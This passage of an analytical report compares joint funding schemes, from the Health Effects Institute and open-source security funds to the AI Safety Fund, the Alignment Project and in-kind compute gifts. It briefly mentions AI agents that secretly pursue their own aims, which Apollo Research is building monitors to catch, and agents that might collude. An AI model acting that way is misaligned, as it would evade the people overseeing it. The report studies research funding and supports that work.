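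The institute appointed a panel of experts to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, who had no stake in the original results. The team first compared samples of the data with the original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and tried to reproduce the published figures. It then tested whether the results still held under different statistical models and after accounting for other possible explanations, such as differences between cities in income, climate or access to health care. HEI's reviewers assessed the team's work separately.

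The results came out in 2000. The team found the data generally sound and closely reproduced the original findings. The link between fine particles and deaths remained under most of the alternative models, though it was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was also associated with deaths, and including it in the analysis weakened the apparent effect of particles. This made it harder to say that fine particles alone were responsible.

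A replication can find analytical errors, but it cannot add data the original researchers never collected. Both studies compared people living in different places, and no statistical adjustment can prove that the places differed only in their air. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence that the original researchers had not made mistakes or hidden anything, and somewhat weaker evidence that particles caused the deaths.

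### Does the separation work?

The reanalysis is good evidence against the suspicion that the institute goes easy on the car makers who pay half its budget, since it supported studies that had led to rules many industries opposed. The complications about education and sulphur dioxide count against the opposite suspicion, that the institute gave the EPA, which pays the other half, the answer it wanted. An institute trying to please the EPA would have had every reason to play them down.

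Some opponents of the EPA's rules were not satisfied by a check they could not repeat themselves. In 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies. His complaint had some merit, since publishing a dataset lets anyone look for mistakes, including people the institute would never have chosen. But health records can identify people even without their names, and participants had not agreed to publication. Giving independent analysts confidential access is a reasonable compromise, though it persuades only people who trust whoever appoints the analysts.

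The sponsors' influence over the choice of topics is a less visible weakness. Publication rules prevent the sponsors from suppressing a finished study, but the sponsors can still affect what the institute considers important enough to study, and they know that it will need their money again. Equal funding also makes the institute fragile. If either sponsor left, the other would be paying for everything, and the institute could no longer claim to be balanced.

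AI safety funds that take company money could easily copy the two committees and the publication rule. The funds would still depend on companies for access to models, just as Krewski's team depended on Harvard and the cancer society for their records. Companies would need to agree to give access before the study began, with no right to withdraw it once the results started to look bad. Full publication would also need an exception for findings that could help an attacker. An independent reviewer should decide when the exception applies, because a company could otherwise use it to hide embarrassing results.

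## Open-source software security after Heartbleed and Log4j

Technology companies have pooled money three times since 2014 to secure software they all use but don't own. The first two efforts, in 2014 and 2022, followed the discovery of serious flaws in OpenSSL and Log4j, which are both free software. The third came in 2026, when AI tools were finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part each time, and Anthropic and OpenAI joined in 2026. These companies are also among the most likely donors to an AI safety fund.

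### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

Open-source software is code that anyone can read, use and change for free. Volunteers maintain much of it, including parts that large companies build into their own products. One such part is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL, which they called Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and ask for the message back. The server would fill the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret keys.

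OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014). The foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative less than three weeks after Heartbleed was announced. Its director, Jim Zemlin, asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, eWeek reported. Twelve agreed, for a total of $3.6m. Five more had joined by the end of May, which would bring the total to $5.1m if they accepted the same terms.

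Free riding is probably only part of the explanation for the $2,000. Any of these companies could have hired another OpenSSL developer for a trivial share of its budget, and a flaw like Heartbleed could cost it far more, so each had reason to pay alone. Most of them had probably not noticed how little money the project had. Zemlin said that every company he called "just wanted to help". Some cheap, shared AI safety work may likewise lack funding mainly because nobody has asked for it.

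Because OpenSSL had so little funding before, most of what the initiative spent on it was almost certainly money the project would not otherwise have received. The spending may not have increased total funding for open-source software, since companies could have cut other gifts to pay for it.

The initiative raised its money without a needs assessment. At the launch nobody had decided how much OpenSSL would get, according to CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. Five weeks later the Linux Foundation (2014) named the first recipients, which were OpenSSL, OpenSSH (a tool for logging in to remote computers) and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. OpenSSL got two full-time developers, and another group received money to audit OpenSSL's code. In June 2015 the Linux Foundation (2015) announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects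 and hired a security specialist, Emily Ratliff, to run the initiative.

### Deciding which software matters

The founders had promised to stop waiting for a crisis and to look for neglected projects in advance, so they needed a way to choose among thousands of packages. In 2015, David Wheeler and Samir Khakimov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, published a first Census for the initiative. It scored several hundred packages from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for signs of risk. A package gained points for having few recent contributors, a record of security flaws or direct exposure to the internet, for being popular, and for being written in C or C++, languages in which memory errors like Heartbleed are easy to make. Experts then looked more closely at the packages with the highest scores.

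This score combined importance with neglect, which is roughly what a funder wants to know. But the authors had to choose the weights themselves, and some of the indicators are ambiguous. A long record of flaws may mean that the code is bad or that many people have checked it. The popularity figures were also weak, because they came from Debian users who had volunteered to report what they installed, and they showed little about the code inside companies' own products.

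Researchers at Harvard and the Linux Foundation changed the method for a second census, which they completed in 2022. They obtained data from firms that scan the software inside their customers' applications, so they could count libraries that no user knowingly installs. They ranked packages by use, without a combined risk score. The ranking was much better evidence of what businesses depended on but a less direct guide to spending, because the most widely used library may already have a well-paid team while one further down the list has a single volunteer.

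### Log4j and the $150m plan

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker only had to get a program to record a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a login box. Log4j could then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

The White House's National Security Council led a summit on open-source security on 13 January 2022. In May the Linux Foundation held another with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020. The two organizations released the Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan at the May summit, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*.

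The plan was a proper needs assessment, with ten streams of work costing about $150m over two years. One stream would publish risk scores for up to 10,000 components, according to Tech Newsday's *Open-source software community releases plan to boost application security* (2022). Another would audit up to 200 of the most critical components every year. Dark Reading's *Linux, OpenSSF Champion Plan to Improve Open Source Security* lists the other eight as education, digital signatures, memory safety, incident response, better scanning, data sharing, lists of each program's components, and better systems for building and distributing software.

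Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30m, about a fifth of the cost. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, called this an "initial tranche", so it shouldn't be treated as the final response. The pledge was eight times what twelve companies had promised after Heartbleed. The costed list, the White House's involvement, or both may have helped. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security* reports that some companies also offered staff.

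Much of the listed work later went ahead in some form. The table matches seven of the ten streams with projects paid for by Alpha-Omega, a fund within OpenSSF.

| Stream in the 2022 plan | Similar work that Alpha-Omega funded |
|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Proof of origin for every package in the official index of Homebrew, a software installer (2024) |
| Memory safety | Rustls, a safer alternative to OpenSSL, and safer code for Linux (2024) |
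| Incident response | Security engineers working in 11 software communities (2026) |
| Better scanning | Scans of more than 9,000 packages (2024) |
| Code audits | More than 60 audits (2025) |
| Component lists | An authoritative list for Python, a programming language (2024) |
| Building and distribution | $1.75m for package registries, from which developers download code (2025) |

The $30m pledged did not necessarily pay for these projects. Google and Microsoft had set up Alpha-Omega with $5m in February 2022, three months before the plan, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. Some of its money was therefore not a response to the May meeting, just as the World Bank's earlier lending was not a response to the Geneva conference on Pakistan. By the end of 2024 Alpha-Omega had granted nearly $8.6m. Even if all of that counted towards the plan, it would be 29% of the pledges and less than 6%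 of the full cost. Companies could also have paid through OpenSSF's other projects or their own staff, so the share actually paid is probably higher.

Incident response seems to have developed slowly. In January 2025, Alpha-Omega's goals for the coming year still included a "Corps of Engineers" to help small projects in a crisis. In June 2026, four years after the plan, the Linux Foundation launched a coalition called Akrites, partly to set up a shared incident response team. A one-off pledge is badly suited to funding an emergency team, because staff must be on call before anything happens, whereas an audit can wait for the next round of grants.

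### What Alpha-Omega learned about spending the money

Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 20 grants to 15 organisations that year, worth $4.5m, of which 63% paid for security staff. More than 91% of donations reached the recipients. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, used Alpha-Omega funding to hire two full-time engineers. Before that, three part-time volunteers had done little more than react to problems.

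Audits can also produce quick results. The makers of the FreeBSD operating system used a $137,500 grant to hire a security firm, which examined the part of the system that runs virtual machines, simulated computers that let several customers share one real machine. The auditors found flaws that could let an attacker inside a virtual machine take over the real one, and FreeBSD's security team promptly fixed them.

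The fund's attempt to help thousands of small projects at once went less well. Contractors analysed more than 9,000 packages in 2024 and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them serious. But the maintainers of small projects, many already working nights and weekends, were reluctant to take on more work. Alpha-Omega concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix." The fund made more progress by starting with Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, and having Airflow's maintainers get to know the people behind the 700 or so packages the tool relied on.

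AI safety funders could run into the same limit if they pay for many more tests of AI systems without paying anyone to act on the results.

### The AI companies' joint gift

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5m from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so there were five separate donors. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, said Amazon's share was $2.5m, exactly a fifth of the total. This suggests that the five donors contributed equally, though the other four may have agreed on different amounts.

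The gift is meant to help maintainers deal with a flood of security reports written with AI. Many early reports were worthless, and in January the founder of cURL, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for them. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, explains that newer models then made the reports much better but no easier to handle. The OpenSSL team now receives about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. AI companies are therefore paying to deal with a burden that their own products help create, which makes the gift less generous than it looks but is also a good reason for them to pay.

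Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* sets a target of bringing advanced AI security tools to at least 10,000 critical projects before attackers can easily get them. Divided equally, $12.5m would be only $1,250 per project, so most will probably get tools and advice rather than an engineer.

Some of the money may not be additional, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already donors. If the shares were equal, those three gave a total of $7.5m, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave $5m. Alpha-Omega had already hoped to raise at least $5m in renewed funding in 2025, and part of the $7.5m may be the next renewal, although AWS calls its own $2.5m an additional investment.

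Two months after the announcement, Alpha-Omega began placing security engineers in open-source communities. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* counts 26 of them and says the programme has been renewed for another six months. The engineers may be paid from the gift or from the fund's ordinary budget, which Alpha-Omega puts at more than $7m a year. The fund estimates that they will check or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, extrapolating from what they reported in two-week surveys. Firmer evidence comes from Drupal, a system for building websites, which published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. The engineers helped Drupal's volunteers keep up, though nobody knows how many of those flaws the volunteers would have fixed alone.

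Companies also started their own projects alongside the joint gift. Poireault counts at least five industry efforts announced within about two months in the middle of 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, a $5bn project to protect Red Hat's business customers, with 400 times the funding of the joint gift. IBM would probably have spent some of that anyway, but free-rider theory predicts this contrast because a company can charge its own customers for security but not everyone who uses OpenSSL.

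In August Anthropic announced a separate $35m fund for open-source developers. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that it consists of credits for using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The fund's face value is nearly three times that of the joint gift, but the credits probably cost Anthropic less than $35m to provide, and a maintainer cannot use them to pay a colleague.

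Akrites is closer to a real pool because its members, more than 20 at the start, pay fees and lend between one and ten engineers each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). It received thousands of reports in its first two months, and its technical chief estimates that 30% were duplicates. A shared team can remove these before they reach the maintainers, whereas under separate grants each project would have to sort its own reports.

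### Did the money fall as the incidents receded?

Unlike disaster relief, which depends heavily on the news, Alpha-Omega's grants kept growing for three years after the Log4j flaw had left the headlines. The fund's totals imply grants of about $4m in 2022 and 2023 together, followed by $4.5m in 2024 and more than $7m in 2025. (The first figure is rough because in 2024 the fund began counting grants in the year when recipients use them.) One likely reason for the growth is that the donors' own security staff ran the fund and constantly saw new attacks.

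The larger ambition faded, however. The Mobilization Plan would have cost about $75m a year, and Alpha-Omega spent roughly a tenth of that in 2025.

The funding response to Heartbleed is harder to judge. The founding companies had promised money for only three years, so those commitments ended in 2017, four years before the Log4j flaw appeared in software that was just as widely used. The $1.2m a year from the first twelve companies could have secured only a small part of the world's open-source code, even if they had all renewed, so Log4j is weak evidence that interest had waned.

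Some basic services are still short of money. In September 2026 OpenSSF's governing board called the funding of package registries unsustainable, according to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. The registries handle trillions of downloads a year, yet many rely on donated computing credits and teams of two or three people. Google, Microsoft, IBM and others signed a pledge to support new funding models, but the pledge sets no prices.

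The board wants registries to earn steady income by selling large companies extra services, such as dedicated support and guaranteed response times, while individuals continue to download for free. This avoids the free-rider problem because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get the services. An AI safety institute could similarly publish its tests for everyone and charge developers for help running them.

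Alpha-Omega has also tried to make its recipients less dependent on its money. It wanted a third of them to find at least one other source of security funding by the end of 2025, and admits that the path to paying for their own security staff is "a long one".

### Who chose the projects

Each company that funded the Core Infrastructure Initiative had a seat on its steering committee, which decided which projects to fund. The launch announcement had said that leading developers would also sit on the committee, but a month later it consisted only of the funders. A separate advisory board, whose members included the Linux developer Alan Cox and the security expert Bruce Schneier, could recommend projects.

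An even smaller group makes the decisions at Alpha-Omega. In 2024 its leadership team consisted of one employee each from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, plus Michael Winser, who had co-founded the fund while working at Google. The team had made all its significant decisions unanimously. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) says the arrangement with three companies helps keep decisions efficient. Keeping them efficient may be harder now that the fund has several more backers.

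The team largely rejects the idea behind the censuses. It sees no useful way to decide whether Python is more critical than Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, and considers both worth funding. It looks for important projects that are ready to start and have an organisation able to hire and manage security staff. This approach avoids Pakistan's problem of having pledges but no finished projects, but it also favours software that already has a foundation behind it. The first Census was designed to find people who maintain a vital library alone, and they are poorly placed to write a proposal or supervise an engineer.

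The companies choose who gets a grant, but maintainers and their communities largely decide how to use it. Their own organisations hire the engineers and manage the work, and Alpha-Omega asks mainly for regular reports.

Company control of Alpha-Omega seems to have done little harm, because the donors want much the same thing as other users of the software. Amazon gains nothing if a flaw in FreeBSD stays hidden. But an AI company's employee on a similar committee might have to vote on whether to investigate a failure of her employer's model, or a competitor's. Alpha-Omega's arrangement would suit a fund for shared testing tools, but a fund for investigations would need to separate its sponsors from its studies, as the Health Effects Institute does.

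## The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

The five companies behind the 2026 gift to open-source security have also paid into joint funds for AI safety research. The first fund, the AI Safety Fund, began in 2023 with just over $10m and has hardly grown since. The UK-led Alignment Project grew from £15m to £27m in seven months, but by August 2026 its organisers no longer expected to hold the second round they had promised for that summer. Companies have since made much larger offers to British research, nearly all in computing time and model credits.

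### How the AI Safety Fund began

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial funding at over $10m and said the companies expected more from other partners. According to a footnote, Packard had not yet formally committed its share.

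The companies wanted outside researchers to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities, partly to keep a promise they had made at the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems. They chose an outside organization, the American non-profit Meridian Institute, to run the fund with an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers. The companies could therefore influence the committee's advice.

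Meridian invited particular researchers to apply for the first round instead of holding an open competition, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explained in April 2024. Twelve recipients shared $4m, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Inviting applicants saves time when few groups can do the work, but it favours researchers whom the organisers already know.

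The fund would pay only for research on deployed models, meaning those that companies had already released. Outside researchers can usually test a released model without special permission, so the fund avoided the access problem that limited METR's investigation at OpenAI. But the rule also excluded models that a company was still testing or used only internally, which must have made the companies more comfortable paying for the research.

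The restriction matters less for tests that developers can reuse. With a first-round grant, the research group SecureBio wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. A developer can use the same questions to test its next model before releasing it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that Nemesys was withholding them until reviewers had considered whether publication could help an attacker.

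### The second round and the loss of the administrator

Meridian invited open applications in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on cybersecurity, offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. The fund kept the restriction to deployed models but promised that critics of its funders could still win grants. Applicants could also let Meridian show their proposals to other philanthropists. This is an easy way to find extra money for good proposals, much like the Global Fund's register of unfunded work.

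The deadline for proposals was 20 January 2025. In May, the Meridian Institute (2025) said it was closing because of a "financial crisis". It blamed a shrinking supply of projects and a hard year for American non-profits, and it laid off most of its staff. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and awarded the grants in November, ten months after the deadline. Meridian's closure probably caused some of the delay. A year-long project proposed in January 2025 would therefore finish in late 2026, after developers had replaced the models it was meant to study.

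The second round gave over $5.2m to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

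The change of manager also weakened the fund's independence. The Forum's board has one employee each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of whom run policy or public affairs. Meridian had told applicants that the fund was independent of its funders, and an outside administrator made that claim more credible. There is no evidence that the companies interfered with the second round, and a grant for catching deceptive agents does not obviously favour them. But the fund no longer has an outside body between the companies and the grants, a protection that the Health Effects Institute has kept for decades.

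The Forum can limit this problem by giving particular decisions to outsiders. It and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, are funding a large trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Independent experts in biosafety and national security will review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. The companies won't make that decision, but the public will still have to trust the reviewers if they withhold any results.

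### Did the total ever grow?

The AI Safety Fund's total has probably not grown by much in nearly three years. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report of December 2025 called the fund a "$12 million initiative". Eight months later, the fund's own web page, *AI Safety Fund*, still described it as "$10 million+". Both descriptions could refer to the same sum. If the total did rise, it rose by less than $2 million.

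The list of supporters has not changed either. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, but neither is listed as a supporter of the fund. The "additional contributions from other partners" that the founders expected in 2023 seem never to have arrived.

The two rounds of grants total about $9.2m. If the fund raised $12m, it had at most $2.8m left before administrative costs. The director's letter in the annual report puts the amount allocated at "more than $10m", which would leave less than $2m. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks". By August 2026 it had announced neither a third round nor a new source of money, so the fund may run out.

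The donors were still interested in joint funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, as did Amazon, which had never supported the Forum's AI Safety Fund. The Forum also paid separately for the laboratory trial. But the AI Safety Fund's supporters had no reason to give to it again. Unlike the Global Fund, it had no fundraising target, no costed list of unfunded work and no date for the next round of pledges.

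### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15m. The first partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three others joined. This brought the total to £27m, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's share was £5.6m (about $7.5m), three-quarters of what eight supporters had announced for the AI Safety Fund in 2023.

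Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the process that followed:

1. Staff checked that each applicant was eligible and scored a short "expression of interest" on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They shortlisted 101.
2. Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert who advised on the plan and budget.
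3. Expert reviewers and a moderation board, independent of the sponsors, assessed the full proposals. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
4. The funders approved 60 projects and issued the grant agreements.

The sponsors do not judge the proposals they helped to write, a separation similar to that between the Health Effects Institute's two committees. The first stage is less reassuring because the timetable gave staff one week between the deadline and the shortlist to reject about 700 applications. That is very little time to recognise an unusual idea from an unknown researcher, though staff may have taken longer in practice.

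The funders turned down 41 of the 101 finalists. If the £27m all went to the 60 winners, the average award was £450,000, and funding the other 41 projects at that average would have cost about £18m. Some of them presumably failed on merit, so £18m is an upper limit on how much more the field could have used immediately. It is still a better guide than the 800 applications, many of which may have been poor or irrelevant. A funder with money to spare could start with the 41 rejected finalists.

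UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that never happens. A university can easily cover a few months of salaries, but a new non-profit may have no reserves, so the rule favours established institutions even though anyone may apply.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names seven members of the project's advisory board, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded. Reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, so the grant does not show that he helped to choose it. Barring every adviser's organisation would exclude some of the best applicants in a field this small. It would be enough for the project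 to publish who withdrew from which decisions.

### Did partners pay only for their own researchers?

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects that CIFAR funds through a research programme it already ran for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta lead all four. Each project gets $165,000 (presumably in Canadian dollars) for one year, with a possible second year. The four grants total $660,000, so the rest of the $1M may be for computing or extensions.

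The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund. Applicants entered a single competition, but several organisations paid the winners, as in a virtual common pot. UK AISI warned applicants in its guidance that other funders might issue agreements with different terms, and OpenAI's grant goes through Renaissance Philanthropy, another partner.

The restriction on Canadian money seems to have done little harm because other partners could fund anyone. Winners included economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. LawZero, a Montreal group, is not among CIFAR's four projects, so another funder evidently paid for it. The flexible money probably served much the same purpose as the partly pooled budget in Hünermund and Licht's simulation.

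Applicants came from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight. National restrictions may explain part of this, but the strongest applicants may also have been concentrated in a few countries. Outsiders would need to see the reviewers' ranking and who paid for each project to assess these explanations.

CIFAR's contribution may also not have increased total funding for AI safety research. Its research programme had already funded 12 AI safety projects and might have spent the same sum on four other Canadian projects. Still, CIFAR's researchers gained computing resources and expert support, and CIFAR did not have to find and assess the researchers by itself.

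### Does OpenAI's money influence the choice?

According to Business Today, OpenAI said its grant does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of vetted projects that the fund can support.

The timing supports this for the first round. UK AISI published its research priorities in July 2025 and planned to make its decisions in November. OpenAI announced its contribution the following February, the same day the government announced the number of winners, and by then it was too late to rewrite the call. At the average award, £5.6m would pay for about 12 projects, and there were 101 finalists to choose from.

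But the rules allowed each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI could have used that right to support projects it liked and leave the uncomfortable ones to others, without changing the official process. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. The project could settle the question by publishing which funder paid for each grant and how the independent reviewers had ranked it. If OpenAI's projects were the next ones down the list, the rankings would confirm its claim.

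Future funding rounds are a more serious concern. OpenAI provided £5.6m, about a fifth of the £27m, and organisers who hope for the same amount again have a reason to avoid topics that might annoy the company, even if it never asks them to.

### The second round

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. But by August, UK AISI had written on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

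In February, the website listed £27m as the total available to the Alignment Project. By August, the institute was reporting that it had awarded over £27m in the first round. The partners had apparently spent everything they had raised on that round, so a second would need new pledges, and nobody had set a date for making them.

The government announced £120m in new funding for the AI Security Institute in October. That could easily pay for another round, but the institute also has to fund its own testing and more than 100 technical staff.

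A cancelled round is worse for researchers than one that nobody promised, because a university group that expected to apply in summer 2026 may have delayed other applications or kept a researcher on in the hope of a grant. The 41 unsuccessful finalists also lost the chance to submit improved proposals. Organisers who have not yet raised the money for a second round would do better to say so.

### The multi-agent safety call

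In 2026, a group of funders tried a simpler arrangement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* invites research on what can go wrong when many AI agents, working for different people and companies, interact. For example, agents that are each safe alone might collude or set off a chain of errors. The foundation's partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also provides support.

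Despite the name, this is closer to a coordinated call than to a standing pooled fund. The partners describe it as a "jointly issued call for proposals", and Schmidt Sciences runs it for them. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce decisions in the autumn. They offered grants of up to $300,000, or up to $1m for larger projects. At those maximums, $10m would pay for between 10 and 33 projects.

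| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year announced | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Money | $10m to $12m | £27m | $10m |
| Grants made | 23 | 60 | Decisions due in autumn 2026 |
| Largest grant offered | $600,000 (2024 call) | £1m | $1m |
| Manager | Frontier Model Forum | UK AISI | Schmidt Sciences |
| AI companies paying | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google |

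A single call needs no permanent administrator, so a closure like Meridian's cannot leave a half-spent fund without a manager. It also creates no expectation of a second round. But the partners will have to negotiate again if they want one.

The funders wrote the list of needs. They based the call on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. These organisations employ people who know the subject well, and the topics are more precise than "AI safety". But a researcher who thinks all three papers leave out the main danger would struggle to fit a proposal to the call.

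Schmidt Sciences has supported all three efforts, and ARIA has supported two. A new fund therefore does not necessarily bring in new donors. If Schmidt Sciences has a fixed budget for AI safety, its contribution to the multi-agent call reduced what it could spend on other AI safety work.

### What in-kind contributions can buy

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250m over five years to British AI safety research, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia supports neither the AI Safety Fund nor the Alignment Project, so most of this in-kind contribution probably adds to existing support rather than replacing it.

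Nvidia will provide $50m of computing a year through British cloud companies that use its chips. Researchers can use this computing only to study the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider British research community, and part is for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and University College London.

How much donated computing helps depends on what researchers are short of. Suppose a group has £1m a year and plans to spend £700,000 on staff and £300,000 on computing. A gift of £300,000 in computing is as good as cash, because the group can use its own £300,000 to hire a few more researchers. A gift of £2m in computing still frees only £300,000 of the group's budget. The remaining £1.7m allows much bigger experiments, but it cannot pay anyone to design them or interpret the results.

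If British safety groups all divided their budgets as in this example, they would need about $167m a year to use $50m of computing, including $117m in cash for other costs. The first round of the Alignment Project totalled about $36m. Some research uses far more computing, especially if it involves training large models, so the true figure could be much lower. But without more cash for salaries, researchers may leave some of Nvidia's gift unused or spend it on experiments of little value.

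The laboratories may also be tempted to stretch the definition of safety. BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt, and SOFAIR is exploring new designs for AI models. Both may produce safer systems, but they could also make AI more capable in ways that have little to do with safety. Whoever allocates the computing will have to judge which experiments count as safety research, and outside reviewers would be better placed to do this than the laboratories themselves.

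Donated computing, such as Nvidia's chips, lets researchers run and modify "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, but not models that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own computers. To use those, researchers need model credits, which pay for sending questions and tasks to one company's models only. Credits usually let researchers observe what a model does but not inspect or change its inner workings.

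Both types of gift can also help the giver's business. Nvidia's computing will bring users to cloud companies that buy its chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. A researcher who builds her experiments on Tinker may well keep paying for it after the credits run out. These business benefits are a reason not to count a gift's full price as generosity, though they don't make the research worse.

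The Alignment Project first asks what a research project needs, then puts together a package of cash, computing credits and expert help. A project in pure mathematics can take nearly all of its support in cash, while a team training models can use more credits. This approach only works if the fund has enough cash to go with the credits.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Ten days after Nvidia's pledge, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government will provide £100m and the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, up to £200m between them, none of it in cash. OpenAI will give £100m in computing and model credits, plus access to its models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic will give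 up to £100m in credits, access and technical support.

Only a third of the £300m can pay for scientists, buildings and equipment, although an organiser could present this as a £300m laboratory. The government did not say how many years its £100m has to last. Over five years it would be £20m a year, alongside up to £40m a year in credits and support. A vaccine laboratory needs a great deal that no AI company can supply as credits, including safe facilities for handling dangerous viruses and people trained to work in them. When the lab was announced, it had no named director, site or start date, so it cannot have had a detailed estimate of how much AI it would use.

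Most of its work is what the Singapore Consensus calls societal resilience. It may protect people from a pathogen designed with AI, but it will not make AI systems safer, so adding the £300m to a total for alignment research would be a mistake.

The companies' contribution could still be worth more than its price if it gives the lab access to tools that are not for sale. A developer may refuse to sell its most capable biological tools to the public for fear of misuse. With access to them, the lab could do work that a richer laboratory without access could not.

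That access also gives the companies power over the lab. Its scientists might discover that a donated model is good at helping people make a pathogen, which the donor would not want them to find. Having both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers helps, because the lab could continue with one company's models if the other withdrew. Google DeepMind may also provide access to its models. But switching suppliers would take time, and credits from one company can't be used at another, so the lab should keep enough cash to pay for the switch.

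## Shared grant rounds among AI safety philanthropists

A few philanthropists give far more than the joint funds that AI companies support. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $409m in 2025, roughly 11 times the value of the Alignment Project's first round. Several other philanthropists now hold shared rounds, in which evaluators review one list of applications and each funder keeps control of its own money. These rounds give funders a fair way to split the cost of a project they all want. But most of the known donors were already paying for AI safety, so the new money these rounds have added is probably much less than their totals.

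### One funder and everyone else

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, gives totals for 2025 and forecasts for 2026. These are the eight funders with the largest forecasts.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
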